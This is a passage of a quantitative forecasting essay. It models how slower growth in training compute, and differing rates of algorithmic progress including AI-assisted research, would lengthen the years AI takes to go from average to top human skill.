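| 3× | 3.1 years | 5.2 years | 8.8 years |
| 2× | 5.0 years | 8.3 years | 14.0 years |
| 1.5× | 8.5 years | 14.2 years | 23.9 years |

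If compute doubles once a year, the crossing time in years equals the number of doublings in the width of the human range. A width of 1.5 OOMs is a factor of about 32, or five doublings, and 4.2 OOMs is a factor of nearly 16,000, or 14 doublings.

The top row shows the present trend for frontier language models, and the bottom row shows roughly how fast a developer's compute would grow if it spent the same amount every year. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If frontier training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the computing power of newly sold chips, the three crossings would take 3.8, 6.3 and 10.6 years.

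Small differences in the growth factor change the crossing time much more when growth is slow. Going from five-fold to four-fold growth adds about seven months to the 2.5-OOM crossing, while going from two-fold to 1.5-fold adds almost six years. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* has the compute of the largest training systems growing 3.55-fold a year until spending stops rising, and 1.4-fold afterwards. A reader commenting on the essay estimated 1.56-fold growth from the supply side, multiplying 1.3-fold growth in chip production by a 1.2-fold improvement in the chips. Both figures are plausible, but crossing 2.5 OOMs takes 17.1 years at 1.4-fold growth and 12.9 at 1.56-fold.

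One-time gains also save more years when growth is slow. The same reader suggested that chipmakers' profit margins would shrink once investment stopped rising. The author replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of a training system's cost, and that eliminating them would save 2.8 of the 22.5 years at 1.4-fold annual growth. Without those margins, the same money would buy about 2.5 times as much compute, which would save only 1.3 years if compute doubled annually.

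### The stretch factor and the added years

If yearly growth falls from $r_1$ to $r_2$, both in OOMs a year, a crossing that takes place entirely after the fall has

$$\text{stretch factor} = \frac{W/r_2}{W/r_1} = \frac{r_1}{r_2} \qquad\qquad \text{added years} = W\left(\frac{1}{r_2} - \frac{1}{r_1}\right)$$

Slowing from four- or five-fold growth to two-fold makes every crossing 2.0 to 2.3 times as long. The added time grows with the width of the range, by 1.7 to 1.9 years per OOM. That is 2.5 to 2.8 extra years for the narrowest range in the table, 4.2 to 4.7 for the middle one and 7.0 to 7.9 for the widest.

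The stretch factor also depends on how fast compute grew before the slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9, which gives a stretch factor between 1.8 and 2.3. This uncertainty affects how a crossing that begins after the slowdown compares with past ones, but not how long it takes.

Whitfill and colleagues found similar delays for a different measure of skill, the *time horizon*, which the research organization METR measures on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a given success rate. In their forecast, which uses OpenAI's spending projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend. The 80% milestone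 is delayed more because more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown.

### A crossing under way when growth slows

Many crossings will have started before 2030. Suppose AI matches the average person *s* years before compute growth breaks from $r_1$ to $r_2$. By then it has covered $r_1 s$ OOMs, and it covers the rest at the slower rate:

$$T = s + \frac{W - r_1 s}{r_2}$$

If $r_1 s$ is already as large as *W*, the crossing finishes before the break and takes $W/r_1$ years as usual.

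If the human range is 2 OOMs wide and the crossing began two years before the break, while compute was growing 4.5-fold (0.65 OOMs) a year, those two years cover 1.3 OOMs. The remaining 0.7 OOMs take another 2.3 years at two-fold growth, so the whole crossing takes 4.3 years. It would take 3.1 years without the break and 6.6 years if all of it came after the break.

The next table applies the formula to different starting dates. Compute grows 4.5-fold a year until the start of 2030 and two-fold afterwards.

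| AI matches the average person at the start of | 1.5 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 9.3 years |
| 2027 | 2.3 years | 4.8 years | 10.4 years |
| 2028 | 2.6 years | 6.0 years | 11.6 years |
| 2029 | 3.8 years | 7.1 years | 12.8 years |
| 2030 or later | 5.0 years | 8.3 years | 14.0 years |
| Any year, if 4.5-fold growth continues | 2.3 years | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |

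For crossings that begin in 2028, the stretch factor does depend on width. It is about 1.2 for the narrowest range, 1.6 for the middle one and 1.8 for the widest, because a narrow crossing is mostly over by 2030, when compute growth slows, while a wide one has barely started.

If AI matches the average person a year later, it matches the best 2.2 years later, provided the crossing is still unfinished in 2030. This is because a year of fast growth covers 0.65 OOMs, which takes 2.2 years at two-fold growth. For the widest range, AI that matches the average person in 2026 matches the best in early 2035, while AI that starts in 2030 gets there at the beginning of 2044, almost nine years later.

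Davidson used a similar break in a toy model of how long AI would take to go from readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. The effective compute of the largest run grows about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, partly because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to it. When the share stops rising, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Davidson assumed that the rising share could contribute one OOM in total, and estimated about eight years to cross a gap of 4 OOMs but only two or three to cross a gap of 2. The formula above gives much the same result: if the rising share contributes the 0.3 OOM-a-year difference between the two rates, its one OOM runs out after 3.3 years, and the two crossings take 7.5 and 2.9 years.

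AI skill growth may also slow later than compute growth does. Another participant in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn how to use much bigger runs. Moving the slowdown from 2030 to 2032 would shorten the widest crossing that begins in 2028 from 11.6 years to 9.3. The right correction is probably smaller, because the same participant attributed part of the lag to algorithms, which would keep improving for a while on the existing compute, and the formula holds algorithms fixed.

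Skill may also rise less with each OOM near the top of the human range, which would lengthen the delay from a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues tested two families of models and saw signs that returns leveled off for the largest ones. When they included this in their forecast, the delay for AI that can complete week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Redwood Research's rank-order model likewise widens the middle range from 2.5 OOMs to 3.3. For a crossing that begins in 2028, the extra 0.8 OOMs adds 2.7 years, because all of it comes after compute growth slows.

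### A gradual decline

Growth would probably slow in stages as developers lost one source of it at a time, although assuming a sudden drop on one date simplifies the arithmetic. If training runs stopped getting longer in about 2027, as Epoch AI expects, and developers did not replace the 1.4-fold that longer runs contribute each year, yearly growth would fall from 4.5-fold to 3.2-fold. A 2.5-OOM crossing that began in 2028 would then take 6.9 years instead of 6.0, assuming in both cases that growth fell to two-fold in 2030.

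A smoother version has growth declining from 4.5-fold to two-fold over five years. If the rate in OOMs falls in a straight line from 0.65 to 0.30, the compute added after *t* years, for *t* up to five, is

$$r_1 t - \frac{(r_1 - r_2)\,t^2}{10}$$

This comes to 2.4 OOMs over the five years, or an average of three-fold growth a year. The table compares it with a sudden drop in growth, for a crossing that begins when the slowdown does.

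| Compute width | 4.5× continues | Decline to 2× over five years | Sudden drop to 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 2.3 years | 2.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.5 OOMs | 3.8 years | 5.4 years | 8.3 years |
| 4.2 OOMs | 6.4 years | 11.0 years | 14.0 years |

A gradual decline adds about five months to the narrowest crossing, which finishes while growth is still close to three-fold. The two wider crossings finish almost three years sooner than they would after an immediate drop. For any crossing that outlasts the decline, five years of steady slowing has the same effect as a sudden break after two and a half years. A forecaster who expects growth to slow steadily between 2028 and 2033 can therefore model a single break in mid-2030 and get the same answer for a wide range.

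### A plateau

If compute stops growing, $r_2$ is zero and the formula has no solution for an unfinished crossing. AI that matched the average person two years before the plateau would have covered 1.3 OOMs, which is 87% of the narrowest width, 52% of the middle one and 31% of the widest. At Redwood Research's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, those 1.3 OOMs would take an AI from the median of a profession to better than about 94% of its members, and it would stay there. AI that matched the average person four years before the plateau would have finished the two narrower crossings.

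Whitfill and colleagues' model also gives no progress at constant compute, because it ties algorithmic progress to compute growth. Skill did rise quickly after GPT-4, even though most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. But part of that gain came from the shift to post-training, which developers can't repeat indefinitely.

A permanent plateau is unlikely because chips improve 1.49-fold per dollar each year, so developers would have to cut their spending by a third every year to keep their compute constant. A temporary plateau, perhaps from a financial crisis or an agreed pause, is easier to imagine. It would lengthen every crossing under way only by its own duration, so two years without growth would turn a six-year crossing into an eight-year one and a 12-year crossing into a 14-year one. A lasting slowdown, by contrast, adds more years to a wide crossing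 than to a narrow one.

### Davidson's gap and speed

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, an undated set of slides on Davidson's framework, also divides a distance in OOMs by a speed to estimate the time between AI that can automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that can automate all of them.

| Case on the slide | Gap | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | about 1 OOM | about 2 OOMs a year | about 0.5 years |
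| Median | about 3.5 OOMs | about 1.3 OOMs a year | about 3 years |
| Conservative | about 8 OOMs | about 0.5 OOMs a year | about 16 years |

These times look much shorter than most of the crossing times above, mainly because the slides count effective compute instead of training compute alone.

According to the slides, effective compute grew about 1 OOM a year over the preceding decade, with 0.5 from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from algorithms. During the crossing, Davidson expected spending to add 0.3 OOMs a year, cheaper computing 0.2 and algorithms 0.8, for a total of 1.3. Raw compute would grow more slowly than before, at 0.5 OOMs a year (about 3.2-fold), but effective compute would grow faster because AI would help researchers improve algorithms twice as fast.

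The split lets us put two-fold compute growth into Davidson's median case. The first row of the next table shows the slide's case, with the answer not rounded to three years.

| Growth of raw compute | Contribution of algorithms | Time to cross 3.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 OOMs a year | 0.8 OOMs a year | 2.7 years |
| 0.3 OOMs a year (2×) | 0.8 OOMs a year | 3.2 years |
| 0.3 OOMs a year (2×) | 0.4 OOMs a year | 5.0 years |
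| 0.3 OOMs a year (2×) | none | 11.6 years |

If algorithms still improved at the rate Davidson expected, slower compute growth would add only about six months to the crossing time. If they didn't improve at all, the crossing would take almost 12 years. Where the crossing time falls between these two cases depends on how fast algorithms improve once compute growth slows.

Davidson's report, unlike the slides, accounts for AI speeding up its own development. With his best-guess inputs, adding bottlenecks that the toy model left out lengthened the crossing from about eight years to 12, and adding automation then cut it to about five. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 10,000 times, the median crossing time was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 and a tenth above 12.5. A constant growth rate leaves out this feedback, so the crossing-time formula probably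 overestimates the time for any domain where AI has already begun to do much of the work of AI research.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time from a base case. In the base case, a 2.5-OOM crossing begins in 2028, and compute grows 4.5-fold a year until 2030 and two-fold a year afterwards. The crossing takes 6.0 years.

| Input | Range tried | Crossing time | Difference |
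|---|---|---|---|
| Compute width | 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs | 2.6 to 11.6 years | 9.0 years |
| Break date | 2032 to 2028 | 3.8 to 8.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Growth after the break | 3× to 1.5× | 4.5 to 8.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Shape of the slowdown | five-year decline from 2030, or a sudden drop | 4.1 to 6.0 years | 1.9 years |
| Growth before the break | 5× to 4× | 5.7 to 6.3 years | 0.6 years |

The width of the human skill range affects the crossing time most, about twice as much as the date when compute growth slows or the growth rate after that. Unfavorable assumptions also compound, so the widest range combined with 1.5-fold growth after 2030 gives a crossing time of 18.4 years.

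If a crossing begins after the break, its length no longer depends on the break date, and growth matters as much as width. Slowing growth from three-fold to 1.5-fold a year lengthens the 2.5-OOM crossing from 5.2 years to 14.2. Widening the range from 1.5 to 4.2 OOMs at two-fold growth lengthens the crossing from 5.0 years to 14.0. Forecasts for a skill in which AI has not yet reached an average level therefore need a good estimate of growth in the 2030s, which is harder to predict than growth over the next few years.

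Some of the uncertainty about width comes from how the human range is defined, and a forecaster can choose between the 2.5- and 4.2-OOM figures by specifying which people the forecast covers. The width remains uncertain even then, because the number of OOMs needed to cross the middle range, which spans 3 standard deviations, depends on how much skill each OOM adds.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM | Width | Crossing time at 2× |
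|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.7 to 1.0 | 3.0 to 4.3 OOMs | 10.0 to 14.2 years |
| Rate that Redwood Research adopts | 1.2 | 2.5 OOMs | 8.3 years |
| Brain size, if compute grows with its square | 3 | 1.0 OOM | 3.3 years |

The range from 3.3 to 14.2 years is wider than the range produced by changing the definitions. Redwood Research expects AI to move closer to the brain figures as it improves, at least once it is well above human level. That would speed up progress mostly after AI had crossed the human range, so the upper rows are the better guide to the crossing time.

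Davidson's results also rank the distance among the most important inputs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post summarizing his research, he calls the difficulty gap "probably the biggest determinant" of how fast the transition would be. His full report varied each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The gap ranked second, behind the total compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. The growth rate of spending was not among the seven inputs he listed as most important. Epoch AI, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis", and like the table above, it depends on which ranges the analyst finds plausible.

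Changing one input at a time also hides the connection between the width of the range and the growth of compute. Davidson argues that if highly capable AI turns out to be easy to train, the gap will be small and AI will also cross it faster, because the largest run will still use a small share of the world's chips and developers can quickly increase that share. Likewise, AI would cross a narrow human range that it enters soon while compute is still growing four- or five-fold a year, and would cross a wide one that it enters late during the slower growth. The shortest and longest times in the tables are therefore more likely than they would be if width and growth were unrelated.

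Forecasters may not recognize the break date when it comes. Six years after the earlier slowdown in frontier compute, Epoch AI's statistical fit dated it to about the start of 2018, with an interval of almost three years, from October 2016 to August 2019. In the base case, moving the break three years later, from 2028 to 2031, shortens the crossing time from 8.3 years to 4.8.

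## Whether algorithmic progress slows when compute does

The crossing times for two-fold growth held algorithms fixed. If algorithms instead become *a* times as efficient each year while training compute grows *g*-fold, the crossing time is

$$T = \frac{W}{\log_{10} g + \log_{10} a}$$

Slower compute growth shrinks the first term in the denominator, but researchers disagree about how it affects the second, algorithmic progress. Algorithms may keep improving at the old pace, improve more slowly because finding better ones takes compute, or improve faster because AI does more of the research.

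### If algorithms keep improving at the old rate

Suppose that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient every year (0.54 OOMs), as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and that compute growth falls from 4.5-fold (0.65 OOMs) to two-fold (0.30 OOMs). The stretch factor is then

$$\frac{0.65 + 0.54}{0.30 + 0.54} \approx 1.4$$

If algorithmic progress stays steady, the slowdown makes a crossing take 1.36 times as long if compute had been growing four-fold a year, and 1.47 times as long if it had been growing five-fold. A 2.5-OOM crossing then takes 3.0 years instead of 2.1, a delay of less than a year. If algorithms stand still, the same crossing takes 8.3 years instead of 3.8, a delay of four and a half years.

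The rate of algorithmic progress can't be observed directly, so Whitfill and colleagues infer it from the growth in time horizon that training compute doesn't explain. Among models built with the same algorithms, they find that the time horizon grows as training compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which takes about 14 times the effective compute. If training compute grew about fourfold, algorithms supplied the remaining factor of 3.5. Small errors in the exponent change this estimate a lot, and its 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

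Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected other estimates. Some cover only pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, while others cover everything developers do to improve a model. They also note that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, settled on four-fold a year, a value between a 2.8-fold yearly gain in training efficiency and a roughly ten-fold yearly fall in the price of running a model. That price also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so four-fold may be a little high for efficiency alone, though the training figure leaves out gains from post-training.

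| What the estimate covers | Algorithmic gain a year | Stretch factor, 4.5× to 2× | 2.5-OOM crossing at 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 1.7 | 5.2 years |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5× | 1.5 | 3.6 years |
| Pretraining, Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 3× | 1.45 | 3.2 years |
| All improvements, from time horizons | 3.5× | 1.4 | 3.0 years |
| All improvements, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 10× | 1.3 | 1.9 years |

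The estimates differ more than six-fold, yet the stretch factor stays between 1.3 and 1.7. The crossing time itself is much more sensitive.

The effects of compute and algorithms on progress are hard to separate. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and finds that horizons grew fivefold for every tenfold rise in compute. Some of that gain came from better algorithms in newer models. Given the 2.8-fold gain at fixed algorithms, the fivefold gain implies that algorithms improved about 3.4-fold for every tenfold rise in compute, or 2.2-fold a year if compute grew 4.5-fold a year. With only the four GPT models in the data, horizons grew 3.2-fold for every tenfold rise in compute, which leaves almost nothing for algorithms. Four data points can't support that conclusion, but they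 show why the interval around 3.5 is so wide.

### If better algorithms need more experiments

Whitfill and colleagues turn the idea that algorithms improve through experiments into a forecast with two equations. A model's time horizon *Y* depends on its effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on *E*, the compute that goes into experiments:

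$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments speeds up algorithmic progress. If λ is 1, doubling experimental compute makes algorithms improve twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. While experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value. If algorithms improved any faster, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the extra experiments could make up for, and progress would slow again. In the settled state, $A^{\beta}$ and $E^{\lambda}$ grow at the same rate, so

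$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of } E$$

with growth in OOMs a year. If labs also split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, and

$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of compute}$$

where γ is the exponent of 0.454. Everything in front of the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues reach this result by assuming that compute, and not researchers' time, limits the search for algorithms. They say that their model therefore rules out an explosion of progress driven by software alone.

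In the crossing-time formula, algorithmic progress would fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.8-fold a year if compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to two-fold. The slowdown would make the crossing take 2.2 times as long, the same factor as for raw compute alone. At the slower rates, the 2.5-OOM crossing would take 4.5 years with algorithmic progress included, compared with 8.3 years for raw compute alone.

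Algorithmic progress would slow gradually, however. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition because, at recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap between the actual rate of algorithmic progress and the rate it would settle at closes within months. The gap closes more slowly when compute grows slowly. If compute doubles each year, halving the gap takes about a year if λ is 1 and two years if λ is 0.5. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a study of agreements to pause AI development, assumes the lower value, so that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. With this lag, a 2.5-OOM crossing that begins on the day compute growth drops takes 4.0 years if λ is 1 and 3.7 years if it is 0.5, a stretch factor of 1.8 to 1.9.

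### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. If the exponent γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

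The line leveled off for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, and the fit improved to 94.9%. A curve with diminishing returns, which produced their longer forecast delays, fitted better still, at 97.2%.

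The test supports the equation for the time horizon over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It provides no evidence about how algorithms improve, because models in the same family share the same algorithms. A constant exponent is equally compatible with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year forever. The claim that algorithmic progress slows with compute therefore depends on the second equation, which Whitfill and colleagues borrowed from the economics of innovation and did not test.

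Whitfill and colleagues also checked what happens if human researchers matter. They replaced *E* with a mix of compute and labor, $E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}$, and assumed that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, not 50%. They set α, the weight on labor, to 0.67, citing Epoch AI's work, but 0.67 seems to be the weight on compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses growth of about 3.7-fold a year in compute, 2.3-fold in researchers and three-fold in algorithmic efficiency. These figures reproduce the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues use for λ/β only if compute has a weight of two-thirds. With that weight, the fall is about 47%, so the correction slightly strengthens their conclusion. For a drop in compute growth from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year, the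 corrected model gives a stretch factor of 2.0.

### The forecast since 2025

Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks in 2033. Their forecast starts from the trend of earlier years, when the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months. Compute growth has not slowed since then, so the effect of a slowdown has not been tested. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and with better chips its compute was set to grow four- to five-fold.

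Time horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's 2026 measurements for a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, the horizon grows eight-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.454, that would require effective compute to grow almost 100-fold a year and algorithms to improve about 22-fold. Algorithms may have improved that much, but more likely the exponent is out of date. It comes from models trained mostly on text, and one commenter on the forum post about task length expected the slope to change once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining. Two models trained heavily with reinforcement learning already had longer horizons than the GPT trend predicted.

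Month-long tasks may therefore come well before 2033. But if the time horizon's exponential growth rate is proportional to that of compute, a faster starting pace changes the dates without changing the factor by which a compute slowdown lengthens the doubling time. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to two-fold, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to nearly nine months, and a seven-month one to about 15.

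### How much research depends on compute

AI companies' budgets suggest that experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. They also cite a finding that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies spend their money sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows how strongly research output responds to it. Compute's share of roughly two-thirds is consistent with its weight in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, though companies can misjudge what they need.

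Compute's share of a research budget shows how much research would suffer from slightly less compute, but not whether researchers could replace compute on a large scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how labs changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed. In their main specification, researchers and compute were substitutes. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must be nearly as large as frontier training runs, the two were strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

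Better algorithms may also need large training runs before they pay off. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold for small models. An extreme version of this idea replaces the product of algorithms and compute with

$$\text{effective compute} = \min(A, C) \times C$$

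An algorithm helps here only if the developer has enough compute to use it. Once *A* has caught up with *C*, effective compute is $C^2$, so if compute doubles each year, effective compute quadruples, however many ideas researchers have. The stretch factor is then about 2.0. But this pattern may have arisen because compute was growing quickly, which gave researchers good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If growth slowed, they might look for a different kind.

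Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that large experiments are essential to algorithmic progress. Its *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in the past decade. The world could therefore run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and that researchers can test prompts and other post-training methods with little compute.

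This is good evidence against the claim that only frontier-sized experiments count. It is much weaker evidence that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate, because the total compute available for experiments grew quickly over the same decade. The rapid progress after GPT-4 with little extra training compute doesn't settle the question either, because labs kept increasing their spending on experiments. Researchers have never had to improve frontier models for several years on slowly growing compute, so any estimate of how they would fare relies on modeling.

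### A tenfold cut in compute

A modified version of the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI development estimates how much progress would slow if a leading AI company suddenly lost nine-tenths of its research compute. In the median case, progress becomes about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The simulation compares two companies with constant compute, one at the original level and the other at a tenth of it, and measures how long each takes to go from one capability level to another.

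The simulation treats effective compute *X* as a stock that a company builds up, with *P* the FLOP a year that it can devote to training:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = P A$$

Multiplying total training compute by today's algorithms, as the crossing-time formula does, would apply each new algorithm to all of a company's past training. The two methods give the same growth rate when compute and algorithms grow steadily, but they differ after a sudden cut in compute. The company keeps its best model, so *X* doesn't fall, but it builds on that model only a tenth as fast. Better algorithms then make up some of the lost speed, until effective compute grows as fast as algorithms improve.

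By then, the smaller company needs better algorithms than the larger one to reach the same level of capability. If it is *N* times slower, its algorithms have to be 10/*N* times as good, and such algorithms are harder to improve. It also has only a tenth of the compute for experiments. Using Whitfill and colleagues' equation for how algorithms improve, these effects combine into

$$N = 10^{\lambda}\left(\frac{10}{N}\right)^{\beta} \quad\text{or}\quad N = 10^{(\lambda+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

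If λ is 0.6 and λ/β is 0.95, *N* is 5.7, close to the simulation's median. The slowdown approaches ten-fold as new ideas become extremely hard to find, and shrinks to 10^λ, the loss of research output alone, if they stay easy to find. If the cut came two years before AI could automate programming, the median would be about five instead of six. The slowdown could also be worse than in the simulation, because some improvements may require training a new model from scratch.

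The six-fold figure is not a stretch factor for slower compute growth. Both companies in the simulation have stopped adding chips, whereas a company whose compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to two-fold a year keeps all its chips and continues to add more. It falls behind the old trend by 0.35 OOMs a year, so after 2.8 years it has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

If a company's compute were instead cut tenfold and then resumed growing 4.5-fold a year, it would return to its old level in about a year and a half. Under Whitfill and colleagues' equations, every later milestone would arrive about that much later, however wide the human range is. Slower growth, by contrast, causes no delay at first, but under the same equations it adds about 2.4 years to a 2.5-OOM crossing and 4.1 years to a 4.2-OOM one.

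### If AI speeds up the research

Algorithmic progress could also accelerate as AI takes over the search for better algorithms. Eth and Davidson consider AI that can do all the research and development at an AI company. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so the chips used to train a frontier model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that number could reach millions within a few years. Eth and Davidson guess that this workforce would shorten the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

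Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.4, each takes 18% less time than the last and progress speeds up without new chips, but if *r* is 0.8, each takes 19% longer and progress slows. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is 1 to 4. They raise the measured values to allow for post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, and each adjustment could double the result.

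Critics reply that AI researchers would be short of compute for experiments. The standard economic formula for two inputs that are hard to substitute sets a ceiling on output when one of them is fixed. With a weight of one half on each input, the ceiling is $2^{-1/\rho}$ times the starting speed, where ρ is negative and measures how hard substitution is. Estimates of ρ from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. A value of −0.4, from American manufacturing, means that AI progress could never exceed about six times its current speed, however many brilliant AI researchers a lab had. A value of −0.2 raises the ceiling to 32 times the current speed.

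Davidson, replying for Forethought, argues that factory data are a poor guide because they come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, and they don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible because abundant researchers could do so much to design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. He expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0, so that compute would limit an acceleration only after several OOMs of progress. But he gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will increase by five OOMs in under a year without new hardware.

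Ho and Whitfill's estimates are less favorable to an acceleration. They put the return to research at about 0.95, counting compute as well as researchers. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the return to adding researchers alone is a third of that, or about 0.3, far below the 1 needed for an acceleration. Most of the disagreement with Eth and Davidson is about this weight. Eth and Davidson attribute all the progress in their estimates to growth in the number of researchers, even though compute was growing too.

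The newest estimates, both from autumn 2026, are close to the threshold for accelerating progress. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in both the share of research tasks it can do and its efficiency at doing them. A lab can't replace a brilliant researcher with any number of mediocre copies, and capable AI is of limited use if the lab can't run enough of it. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough. The interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerated in 49% of simulations. The calculation covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the true chance is presumably lower if compute for experiments and training is in short supply.

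Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point on the index made AI research 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. Even if the engineers are right, the gain is only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, but expect the gain per point to rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how useful the company finds them, but the chips that run them are unavailable for experiments.

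A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each improvement in algorithms leads to about 0.6 of a further improvement, which leads to 0.6 of that, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original gain. But progress still depends on growth in the outside inputs. If compute and staff both grew half as fast, the rate of progress would also halve, though from a higher starting rate. A weak loop therefore shortens crossings but has little effect on the stretch factor, which falls only if the loop strengthens during the slowdown.

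AI would not have to cause an explosion to offset slower compute growth. If algorithms would otherwise have kept improving 3.5-fold a year, they would need to improve 7.9-fold a year, which is about 1.65 times as fast in orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress would otherwise have slowed in proportion to compute, AI would have to make it about 3.6 times as fast. Both speedups are below the ceiling of six from the manufacturing estimate, but a lab would have to sustain them for years while ideas became harder to find. At a return of 0.95, a one-time tenfold increase in all research inputs eventually makes algorithms about nine times as efficient, which offsets about a year and a half of slower compute growth. If only the number of researchers rises tenfold, efficiency about doubles, which offsets six months.

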